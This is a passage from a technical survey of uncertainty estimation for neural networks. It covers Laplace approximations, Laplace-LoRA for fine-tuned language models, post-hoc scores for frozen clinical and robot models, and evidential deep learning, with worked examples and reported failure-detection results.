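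$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential turns the loss back into a posterior, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian:

$$p(\theta\mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\theta^*,\, H^{-1}\big)$$

The covariance is the inverse of the curvature, so flat directions get wide distributions. Suppose there is only one weight. With a curvature of 100, moving the weight by 1 raises the loss by 50, and the weight's standard deviation is 0.1. With a curvature of 0.01, the same move raises the loss by 0.005, and the standard deviation is 10. In the second case, many values of the weight fit the data almost equally well, and the network's prediction may depend on which one training reached.

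Each training example adds to the curvature, so the Gaussian narrows with more data, whereas the spread from dropout with a fixed rate does not necessarily narrow.

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) replaces the sum of the training losses with their mean, so the Gaussian no longer narrows just because the data set is larger. This change makes it possible to work with far fewer directions in weight space, but an epistemic estimate should narrow as the data set grows.

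### Cheaper forms of the Hessian

The Hessian of a network with 1 million weights has 1 trillion entries. It can also have negative curvature in some directions, since training rarely stops at an exact minimum, and a Gaussian cannot have a negative variance. Most implementations avoid negative curvature with the generalized Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix. For two classes and a single logit $f$, it is

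$$G = \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,J(x_n)\,J(x_n)^\top, \qquad H \approx G + \lambda I$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted probability for training example $n$ and $J(x)$ lists the derivatives of the logit with respect to each weight. The GGN matrix leaves out the second derivatives of the network's output, which amounts to treating the network as linear in its weights.

The factor $p_n(1-p_n)$ is 0.25 for a training example predicted with probability 0.5 and about 0.01 for one predicted with probability 0.99. If a network fits nearly all its training examples with very high confidence, the data add little curvature, so the prior determines much of the uncertainty.

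The GGN matrix is as large as the Hessian, so large networks need a further simplification. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) handles each layer separately. It stores one matrix for how the layer's inputs vary together and another for how the gradients at its outputs vary together, and combines the two to approximate the curvature of the whole layer. The diagonal form stores only one curvature per weight. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the costs are:

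| Form | Numbers stored | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for the layer | 1 trillion | Correlations with other layers |
| KFAC | 2 million | The same, plus any dependence between the layer's inputs and its gradients |
| Diagonal | 1 million | All correlations between weights |

The diagonal form, like a mean-field Gaussian, can badly understate uncertainty when weights vary together. Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal forms performed significantly worse than KFAC on image classification.

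A last-layer Laplace approximation applies the Gaussian only to the final layer's weights and keeps all earlier weights fixed. A last layer with 512 features and ten classes has 5,120 weights, so even its full matrix has only 26 million entries. Gillis and Trappenberg consider last-layer versions the most practical. In experiments by Daxberger and colleagues, last-layer versions usually worked better than a Gaussian over all the weights of an already trained network. The all-weights version was more prone to underfitting, meaning that its averaged predictions fit the data poorly. Daxberger and colleagues use a last-layer KFAC version by default, which adds almost no time to training and running one network. Ensembles, variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo took two to five times as long as one network.

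### Predicting with a linearised network

The obvious way to use the Gaussian is to draw weights from it, run the network with each draw and average the predictions. This can work badly because the loss may be flat in some direction near the trained weights but not further away.

Suppose a network with two weights has output $w_1 w_2 x$, and training it on one example with input 1 and target 1 ends at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. Raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the output, so the loss is flat and the Gaussian is wide in that direction. A sample far along that direction, such as $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = -2$, gives an output of −8 on the training example instead of 1.

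The remedy is to predict with a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights:

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta^*) + J(x)^\top(\theta-\theta^*)$$

In the example, the linearised output at $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = -2$ is $1 + 3 - 3 = 1$, which still fits the training data. As Daxberger and colleagues recount, Immer and colleagues explained in 2021 that predictions in general should use the linearised network, because the GGN matrix is already computed as if the network were linear in its weights. For a last-layer version, the linear formula is exact because the logits are a linear function of the last layer's weights.

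*Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) describes another remedy for underfitting, in which Miani and colleagues build the approximation from directions along which the Hessian is zero.

A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. The logit for input $x$ therefore has a mean equal to the original network's logit and a variance of

$$v(x) = J(x)^\top H^{-1} J(x)$$

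This variance is large when the logit depends on weights that the training data did not determine well.

### Lower confidence without a better ranking

With two classes, the predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ over the Gaussian distribution of the logit. That average has no exact formula. The probit approximation replaces the sigmoid with a rescaled Gaussian cumulative distribution function that has the same slope at zero, which gives

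$$\bar p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

for a logit with mean $m$ and variance $v$. If the mean is 4, the probability is 0.98 when $v = 0$ and 0.86 when $v = 10$.

The formula moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so the network predicts the same class as before and makes the same errors. Any improvement in failure detection must therefore come from a better ranking of those errors. If $v$ is the same for every input, confidence falls everywhere and the ranking does not change. Only a variance that depends on the input can change it, as two inputs with mean logits of 4 and 2.5 show:

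| Input | Softmax confidence | Confidence if $v=10$ for both | Confidence if $v=10$ for A and 1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mean logit 4) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| B (mean logit 2.5) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

If A is an error and B is correct, only the last column ranks them properly. A shared variance of 10 makes a fixed threshold stricter, so a threshold of 0.9 would now flag both inputs. Raising the threshold on the original softmax confidence to 0.992 would have exactly the same effect. With more than two classes, a shared variance divides all the logits by the same number. This can change how some predictions rank by confidence, but it uses no information about where the network lacks data.

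Daxberger and colleagues found a large fall in confidence with almost no change in ranking when they tested OOD detection. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their average confidence on unfamiliar images and their OOD AUROC:

| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Laplace, default version | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Laplace, version chosen for robustness to shifted data | 55.7% | 0.924 |
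| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |

The robust Laplace version lowered confidence twice as much as the ensemble did, but the ensemble improved the AUROC about six times as much. The table reports OOD detection rather than failure detection, but it shows that a fall in average confidence is poor evidence of a better detector.

### Sensitivity to the prior precision

In a direction where the training data add no curvature, the curvature is $\lambda$ and the variance is $1/\lambda$. The prior precision therefore matters most for inputs that depend on poorly determined weights, which are the ones an epistemic estimator is supposed to flag. Suppose such an input has a mean logit of 4 and a variance of 10 when $\lambda = 1$. Raising $\lambda$ to 4 reduces the variance to 2.5 and raises the confidence from 0.86 to 0.94. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would flag the prediction when $\lambda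 = 1$ but accept it when $\lambda = 4$.

Users can choose $\lambda$ with validation data or by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. Maximising the marginal likelihood needs no validation data, but Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that its usual approximation depends on the arbitrary scaling of the weights. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the size of the weights and the curvature, and therefore the chosen $\lambda$.

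Pal and Rai made 20 rescaled copies of one network trained on small images of clothing. All the copies gave the same predictions before the Laplace approximation was applied. Afterwards, the chosen precisions differed by a factor of up to 4.1, and the probability of a class for the same image differed by up to 0.26. Converting every copy to a standard scaling before the approximation removed the differences.

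The random rescaling was artificial, but ordinary training can also produce badly scaled weights. With KFAC applied to all layers of a plain CIFAR-10 network, average confidence was 53 percent although accuracy was 77 percent. The standard scaling raised confidence to 64 percent. It made almost no difference to last-layer versions of three ResNet models, whose weights were already well scaled after training. These experiments measured calibration and log loss, so they don't show how much the choice of $\lambda$ affects the ranking of errors.

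### One solution and fixed features

The Gaussian covers the area around a single trained solution, so its samples have the limited variety that Fort and colleagues observed. If the posterior has another peak where the network would classify a lesion correctly, the Laplace approximation does not include it.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) found that placing a Gaussian around each member made ensembles of 20 networks perform worse, although it improved single networks. The paper used last-layer Laplace approximations on two image collections, a set of film reviews and a set of molecules, and ranked five methods by the log-likelihood of test data, with 1 as the best rank. For single networks, the Laplace approximation had an average rank of 3.1 and the unmodified network 4.6. For ensembles of 20, the Laplace version had an average rank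 of 3.4 and the plain ensemble 2.2.

One possible reason is that Jordahn and colleagues tuned each Gaussian to make its own network well calibrated, and averaging 20 such networks then lowered confidence too far. Shrinking the Gaussians improved the log-likelihood of the Laplace ensembles on both image collections, which is consistent with this explanation. The Laplace versions of large ensembles were slightly better at OOD detection but gave worse probabilities on ordinary inputs.

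A last-layer version also treats the features from earlier layers as certain, so it has the same weakness as ensemble heads on one backbone. If a malignant lesion has the same features as a typical benign one, it gets the same prediction and the same small variance, so the system accepts the error. A Gaussian over all layers could assign the two images different variances, but it takes more computation and is more prone to underfitting.

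### Fine-tuned language models

Language models have billions of weights, but fine-tuning often trains only a small number of added ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 17 million weights, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for it has about 66,000.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to these adapters in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) and called the method Laplace-LoRA. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of questions with a fixed list of answers. They used KFAC and compressed its larger matrices because the adapters had about 6 million weights in total, still too many for a full Hessian. They predicted with the linearised network.

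Fine-tuning on small data sets made the model very overconfident. On the smaller version of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning with two possible answers, accuracy was 67 percent and the expected calibration error was 31 percent. Laplace-LoRA reduced the calibration error to 2 percent with almost no change in accuracy. The calibration error was still 25 percent with an ensemble of three fine-tuned models and 23 percent with a last-layer Laplace approximation.

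Most of this gain probably came from lower confidence overall. Yang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number chosen on validation data. On questions with two answers, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of the predictions at all, yet it achieved roughly 90 to 99 percent of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in log loss:

| Two-answer test | Fine-tuned model | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
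|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The small remaining difference could reflect a better ranking, but log loss cannot separate that from better calibration.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested Laplace-LoRA on newer models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and found its results inconsistent across data sets. It also needed far more memory for prediction than the other methods, and the gap grew with model size. The 1 to 5 percent increase in memory that Yang and colleagues reported covers only fine-tuning and fitting the Gaussian. Linearised prediction also needs the derivatives of the logits with respect to the adapter weights for every new input.

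In one experiment, Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images and measured the average predictive entropy of the model's errors. It was much higher with Laplace-LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, but temperature scaling was again competitive. Higher average entropy on errors helps a failure detector only if the entropy of correct predictions rises less. On WinoGrande, Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but all the methods converged to similar results as it grew.

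## Uncertainty for a trained network that must not change

A hospital that has validated a network on its own patients may have to repeat the validation if the network's weights change. Other users cannot change the weights because they access the network through a service that returns only probabilities. *SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical vision models with both restrictions.

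These restrictions rule out several of the estimators described so far. A deep ensemble needs more training runs, and Monte Carlo dropout needs a network trained with dropout. Both also normally replace the original prediction with an average.

Some methods preserve only part of a prediction. Temperature scaling, for example, keeps the predicted class but changes its probability. That is harmless if a doctor sees only the class, but it matters if the hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 20 percent. The main post-hoc methods compare as follows:

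| Method | Access needed | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Output probabilities, labelled examples | Predicted class |
| Crop consistency | Output probabilities for parts of an image | Whole prediction |
| Learned error predictor | Inputs and outputs, labelled examples | Whole prediction |
| Evidential Transformation Network | Last features and logits, labelled examples | Predicted class |
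| Feature distance (Mahalanobis, DDU) | Internal features, labelled training data | Whole prediction |
| Kernel-variance heads | Internal features, training inputs | Whole prediction |
| Gaussian Process Activations | Activations and weights, training inputs | Average logits |
| Weight perturbation | Weights | Whole prediction, if the original network still decides |
| Linearised Laplace approximation | Gradients, training data | Predicted class, with two classes |

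### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the earlier baseline for Laplace-LoRA, divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$. It needs only the output probabilities, because their logarithms equal the logits up to a shared constant. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class does not change.

Changing $T$ cannot reorder inputs when there are only two classes. With three or more it can, as an example from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows:

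| Input | Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Input A has two classes with logits moderately below its top logit, while input B has one very close to the top and one far below. At very low temperatures, only the gap between the top two logits matters, so A gets the higher confidence. At very high temperatures, the ranking depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit, so B gets the higher confidence.

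*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that such swaps can help only the vanishingly small set of inputs whose confidences are equal at the chosen temperature. That condition is too narrow, because two inputs also swap order if their confidences cross at any temperature between $T=1$ and the chosen one. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), three images are ranked differently at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. But the new order is not necessarily better for finding errors, because operators usually choose $T$ to minimise log loss on labelled examples.

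### A different scale for each input

An Evidential Transformation Network rescales the logits by a different amount for each input. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, train a small network that takes the frozen network's last hidden features and returns a distribution over a positive factor $A$. They draw several values of $A$ and use each one to turn the logits $z$ into

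$$\alpha = \log\big(1+e^{Az}\big) + b$$

These are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a type of second-order distribution. The final prediction averages over the draws. Multiplying the logits by a positive factor preserves their order, so the predicted class stays the same as long as the learned constants $b$ do not favour some classes over others. Because $A$ varies between inputs, the ranking of inputs by uncertainty can change even with two classes.

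Chun and colleagues measured error detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), counting correct predictions as positives. A random ranking has an expected AUPR equal to the classifier's accuracy, so AUPR is hard to compare between classifiers with different accuracies. On CIFAR-10, their method had an AUPR of 98.99 percent and a deep ensemble had 98.93 percent, with nearly equal accuracies of about 90.7 percent. On ImageNet, their method had an AUPR of 88.0 percent and a fine-tuned network had 79.0 percent, but fine-tuning had reduced that network's accuracy to 46.0 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for their method. Yet the fine-tuned network's AUPR was 61 percent of the way from random to perfect, compared with 41 percent for their method.

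A single fixed factor for all inputs is a fairer baseline because it also keeps the original network's accuracy. On ImageNet, it was slightly better than the input-dependent factor when the largest probability was used to detect errors. The input-dependent factor was clearly better at OOD detection, where the fixed factor scored 21.5 percent lower when both used mutual information. On two sets of multiple-choice questions for a language model, the input-dependent factor was close to the best baselines at error detection, scoring 97.6 percent against 97.1 on one set and 97.15 against 97.18 on the other.

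### Comparing an image with its parts

SpatialUQ needs only output probabilities. It runs the frozen network on the whole image and on five fixed crops, which are the four quadrants and the centre, each enlarged to full size. If $p$ is the prediction for the whole image, $q$ the average prediction for the crops and $m$ the average of $p$ and $q$, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD} = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

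This is the earlier formula for mutual information with two sampled predictions. Here it measures disagreement between views of one image rather than between networks that fit the training data equally well, so Mahbub and colleagues are making an interpretation when they call it epistemic.

They tested it on 25,596 chest X-rays with a network that gives a separate probability for each of 14 findings. They computed the divergence for each finding and averaged the results:

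| Score | Requirements beyond output probabilities | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialUQ combined with three other output scores | Labelled examples | 0.832 |
| Ensemble of five networks | Further training runs | 0.813 |
| Average absolute difference between $p$ and $q$ | None | 0.790 |
| SpatialUQ | None | 0.784 |
| ODIN | Gradients | 0.759 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features, training data | 0.754 |
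| DDU | Features, training data | 0.754 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout in the network | 0.664 |
| Largest probability, reversed | None | 0.401 |
| Predictive entropy | None | 0.177 |

SpatialUQ took six passes per image, compared with 30 for dropout. Dropout was one of the weaker baselines, so comparing SpatialUQ with it makes SpatialUQ look better than a comparison with a stronger baseline would. Applying the same divergence to changes in brightness, contrast and noise instead of crops gave 0.755, so most of the signal does not depend on cropping.

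In this test, Mahbub and colleagues counted the quarter of images with the worst Brier scores as failures, so a failure was not necessarily a wrong diagnosis. For some of these images, the network may have scored the right findings above any sensible threshold.

Entropy's AUROC of 0.177 means that failures usually had lower entropy than other images. Reversing the sign would give 0.823, better than both SpatialUQ and the ensemble. Mahbub and colleagues attribute this pattern to overconfidence caused by the training loss. An operator would need labelled examples to discover that the sign should be reversed. The combined score used labelled examples, and removing entropy from it lowered its AUROC from 0.832 to 0.788, while removing SpatialUQ lowered it only to 0.827.

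SpatialUQ was much less useful where softmax confidence already detected failures well. On ImageNet, its failure AUROC was between 0.641 and 0.717 for three networks, compared with 0.913 to 0.923 for softmax confidence. Combining both with other output scores raised the AUROC to between 0.917 and 0.937. When Mahbub and colleagues applied the X-ray network to a very different collection, dropout scored 0.764 and SpatialUQ scored 0.614.

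Using crops can make a correct prediction look uncertain when the lesion is small. Suppose a network correctly gives a nodule a probability of 0.9 on the whole X-ray. It also gives 0.9 on the one crop that contains the nodule, but 0.1 on the other four. The average over the crops is 0.26, so the correct prediction gets a high uncertainty score. Consistent with this, the AUROC was 0.368 for nodules and 0.979 for pneumonia, which usually affects a larger area.

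Even on the original X-rays, reviewing a realistic share of the images would miss most failures. Sending the 9.2 percent of images with the highest scores to a radiologist caught 20 percent of the failures. About 55 percent of the images sent were failures, compared with 25 percent in a random selection.

### Learning to predict the error

With labelled examples, an operator can train a second network to predict the first one's errors. Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, do this for regression. Their second network takes the input $x$ and the frozen prediction $f(x)$, and returns a variance $g$ that minimises

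$$\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2g} + \frac{1}{2}\log g$$

The best value of $g$ at an input is the expected squared error there. For example, if errors on similar inputs are 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the best value is $(1+9)/2 = 5$. The estimate therefore includes both noise in the data and systematic mistakes by the frozen network.

Bramlage and Curio tested the method on a network that estimates the distance to objects in photographs of rooms. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for an ensemble of five networks. They trained the second network on a tenth of the original training images. Using images that the first network has never seen would be safer, because its errors on training images may be unusually small.

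The result was the opposite for out-of-distribution detection. The ensemble distinguished mirror-image photographs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the learned predictor before Bramlage and Curio added altered images to its training set.

### Distance from the training features

Feature-distance scores compare an input's internal features with those of the training data. The features are usually the numbers $\phi(x)$ that enter the network's last layer. For the Mahalanobis distance, an operator computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

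$$d(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. If the features are independent, a shift of 0.5 in one of them adds 0.25 to the score when its standard deviation is 1, but 25 when its standard deviation is 0.1.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a separate Gaussian to the training features of each class and scores an input by the combined density at its features. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty. Neither method changes the network's prediction.

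Both scores measure how familiar an input is, so they can miss errors on familiar-looking inputs. On the chest X-rays, both had a lower failure AUROC than SpatialUQ, despite needing access to the features and the training data.

Feature distances may also repeat information already in softmax confidence, because the last layer computes its logits from the same features. Shin and Kim found that feature-based detectors mostly measure how well the classes separate, which adds little when combined with softmax confidence. Their detector, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation from the features, then uses the remaining variation to measure the distance to nearby training examples of each class. Some of this remaining variation has almost no effect on the logits, so softmax confidence does not capture it.

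### Kernel-variance heads for robot policies

Many robot policies return movements instead of class probabilities, so they have no softmax confidence to threshold. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) attaches distance-based scores to one such policy, which takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position and returns a sequence of movements.

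Each added part, or head, compares the features $z$ of a new situation with the features $z_1,\dots,z_N$ of the training demonstrations, after rescaling them much as the Mahalanobis distance does. It measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel and returns the variance of a Gaussian process, a standard model of an unknown function:

$$k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right), \qquad u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

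Here $k(z,Z)$ lists the similarities between $z$ and the demonstrations, $K$ contains the similarities among the demonstrations, $\ell$ sets the distance scale and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single demonstration and $\lambda = 0.001$, the score is 0.001 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and almost 1 at $3\ell$. Computing the score requires no record of success or failure and does not change the policy's movements.

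Keller and colleagues tested one head on the part of the policy that processes images and language, called the backbone, and one on the decoder that produces the movements. They compared both with the disagreement between two separately trained policies on ten simulated household tasks. "Within tasks" in the table means that the score had to distinguish failures from successes on the same task:

| Score | Correlation with task success | Failure AUROC within tasks, standard starts | Failure AUROC within tasks, altered inputs |
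|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone head | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Decoder head | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The first column makes all the scores look better than they are, because at first the policy had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven. Simply counting the demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, higher than that of any uncertainty score.

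Within a task, the scores were barely better than chance on standard starting situations. This is partly because 44 percent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts at the same starting situation, which no score computed before an attempt can predict.

Keller and colleagues then trained new policies and altered the inputs, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording an instruction. All three scores improved. The decoder head beat two-policy disagreement by a small but statistically clear 0.03 (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.05). The heads also needed much less computation. In the first experiment, scoring 500 starting situations on a graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with the backbone head and 38.8 minutes with two policies.

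A separate test measured how well the scores detected the alterations themselves. The average AUROC was 0.86 for the decoder head, 0.81 for the backbone head and 0.80 for two policies. Some alterations were harmless. Mild image noise, for example, raised one camera's uncertainty score without reducing the success rate.

An alarm is useful only if something can respond better than the original policy. When the camera on the robot's wrist went black, a backup policy trained for such problems succeeded 50 percent of the time, while the original policy never succeeded. But when something partly hid the target object, the backup's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original's.

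### Gaussian Process Activations

Gaussian Process Activations use almost the same variance formula inside the network. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) replaces a layer's activation function, such as a ReLU, with a Gaussian process. It sets the prior mean to the original function, then fits the process to that function's values at the training inputs. Because these values equal the prior mean, fitting leaves the mean unchanged everywhere and affects only the variance, which grows with distance from the training activations.

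The method then carries this variance through the remaining layers to the logits. It treats the inputs to each unit as independent, so a unit that adds two inputs with weights 2 and −1 and variances 0.1 and 0.3 has an output variance of $4\times0.1 + 1\times0.3 = 0.7$. The method needs only one pass, and the average logits equal the original ones.

The final probabilities can still change, because the method shrinks each logit according to its own variance, using the probit approximation described earlier. A logit of 4 with a variance of 10 becomes 1.8, while a rival logit of 3 with no variance stays at 3, so the rival ends up with the higher probability. To guarantee the original class, an operator has to take it from the average logits.

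Bergna and colleagues' main classification tests measured calibration and OOD detection, so they do not show how well the variance distinguishes errors from correct predictions. For one CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers rose from 0.885 to 0.931. A variational form of the Laplace approximation reached 0.928 but took about 100 times as long at test time.

### Feature collapse

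All feature-based scores fail if the frozen network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. Such a score has the form $s(x) = h(\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ denotes the features, so if $\phi(x') = \phi(x)$, then $s(x') = s(x)$ for any $h$. Ensemble heads on a shared backbone and last-layer Laplace approximations fail in the same way.

Training can cause feature collapse because it rewards a classifier for ignoring differences that do not help separate the training classes. If colour was irrelevant to every lesion in the training set, the network may discard it, even though colour would identify a new and dangerous type. Constraints during training can help keep different inputs apart, but adding them to a finished network requires retraining it. The original DDU uses such constraints, so applying it to an ordinary frozen network removes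 part of its protection against feature collapse.

Features from an earlier layer may still contain the lost difference. When Keller and colleagues shifted the robot's reported hand position by 3 cm, a head on the raw position data detected every shift, with an AUROC of 1.00, while the backbone head was at chance. The backbone head compresses 2,888 numbers, only eight of which describe the robot's position, into 512, and this compression, rather than the network, may have removed the difference.

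### Perturbing the weights

A slightly altered copy of a network can distinguish inputs that have the same features in the original. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make four copies of a robot policy and add small random changes to each copy's weights. The original policy still controls the robot, and the uncertainty score is the variance of the movements that the original and the copies propose. Unlike the Laplace approximation, the method does not use the curvature of the loss to decide which weights can vary, so there is less reason to think it represents the posterior.

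Lee and Har tested it on 6,000 simulated attempts with changed positions, surroundings or objects. They used the highest score during each attempt to predict failure:

| Score | Average failure AUROC, simulation | Failure AUROC, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Entropy of sampled movements | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Feature novelty, learned predictor | 0.736 | 0.948 |
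| Feature novelty, distance to clusters | 0.625 | 0.822 |

These figures are not comparable with those of Keller and colleagues, who scored each situation before the robot moved. Failed attempts also tend to last longer, so their highest score is taken from more scores and is usually higher as a result. This may have raised the AUROC of every method in the table.

Feature novelty worked best on the real robot, which had learned with a green cup and then had to move a black one. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure may be more closely correlated in such a simple setting. The test included only 20 failures, so the ranking is uncertain.

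Weight perturbation needs no training, but its strength needs tuning. Lee and Har chose the strength for the real robot from 30 attempts with known outcomes, ten of them failures. On those attempts, the AUROC was 0.75 at the best strength and 0.40, worse than chance, at three times that strength. An operator who has not yet seen the robot fail could not tune the strength this way.

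## Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a second-order distribution directly, so it doesn't need repeated runs or several networks. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the best-known version for classifiers. The network has the usual layers, but its last step outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability.

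### Evidence and vacuity

The evidence $e_k$ for class $k$ is a number that cannot be negative. Sensoy and colleagues obtain it by replacing the softmax function with a ReLU. Adding one to each value gives the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution over probability vectors. With $K$ classes, the main quantities are

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

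Here $\hat p_k$ is the average predicted probability of class $k$, and $u$ is the vacuity, which measures the lack of evidence. Updating a flat prior over probability vectors on $e_k$ examples of each class $k$ gives a Dirichlet distribution with exactly these parameters. The network's evidence is not a real count, however, and training determines whether it behaves like one.

Three inputs to a ten-class problem show how the scores differ:

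| Evidence | Largest probability | Vacuity | Total uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on one class | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.055 |
| 45 on each of two classes | 0.46 | 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.056 |
| None | 0.10 | 1 | 3.32 | 0.539 |

In the first row, one parameter is 91 and the other nine are 1, so $S = 100$. The second row has the same $S$ and therefore the same vacuity, but if its probabilities are correct, the predicted class is wrong 54 percent of the time. A detector that used vacuity alone would treat the two inputs alike. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate term, dissonance, for uncertainty from conflicting evidence.

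The largest probability reacts to both problems. Every class has a parameter of at least 1, so with ten classes the largest probability cannot exceed $1 - 0.9u$. A system that accepts only predictions with a probability of at least 0.9 therefore rejects every input with a vacuity above 0.11. Adding a separate vacuity alarm would change the system's decisions only if the alarm's threshold were below 0.11.

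### The loss and the regularizer

For each training example, Sensoy and colleagues minimise the squared error expected under the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence grows. In the ten-class example, evidence of 90 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.01, no evidence gives 0.98, and evidence of 90 on a wrong class gives 1.81. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced too much evidence and less stable results.

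A regularizer discourages evidence for wrong classes. It sets the evidence for the correct class to zero, then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting Dirichlet distribution from a flat one. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, which gives the network time to learn difficult examples before the full penalty applies. At full weight, evidence of 90 on a wrong class adds a penalty of 19.6, far more than the squared error.

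This penalty also affects ambiguous inputs. Suppose a handwritten digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and the training set contains thousands of similar digits. With evidence of 45 on each class, the expected squared error is 0.51. But whichever label is correct, the other class has 45 units of wrong evidence, which adds a penalty of 14.3. With no evidence, the total loss is 0.98. Training with the penalty at full weight therefore pushes the network towards a vacuity near 1, even though it has seen many similar examples. This helps a failure detector, because the prediction is likely to be wrong, but it means that vacuity measures more than missing knowledge.

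In the original tests, the evidential network was about as accurate as an ordinary one on handwritten digits (99.3 percent against 99.4). On five CIFAR-10 classes, it reached 83 percent, compared with 76 for the ordinary network and 79 for a deep ensemble. It also had higher predictive entropy than the other methods on images from the five classes left out of training. As Sensoy and colleagues made the vacuity threshold stricter, the accuracy of the accepted predictions rose to 100 percent. They plotted this only for their own method, so we can't tell from the plot whether vacuity detects errors better than softmax confidence.

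### Examples with no evidence

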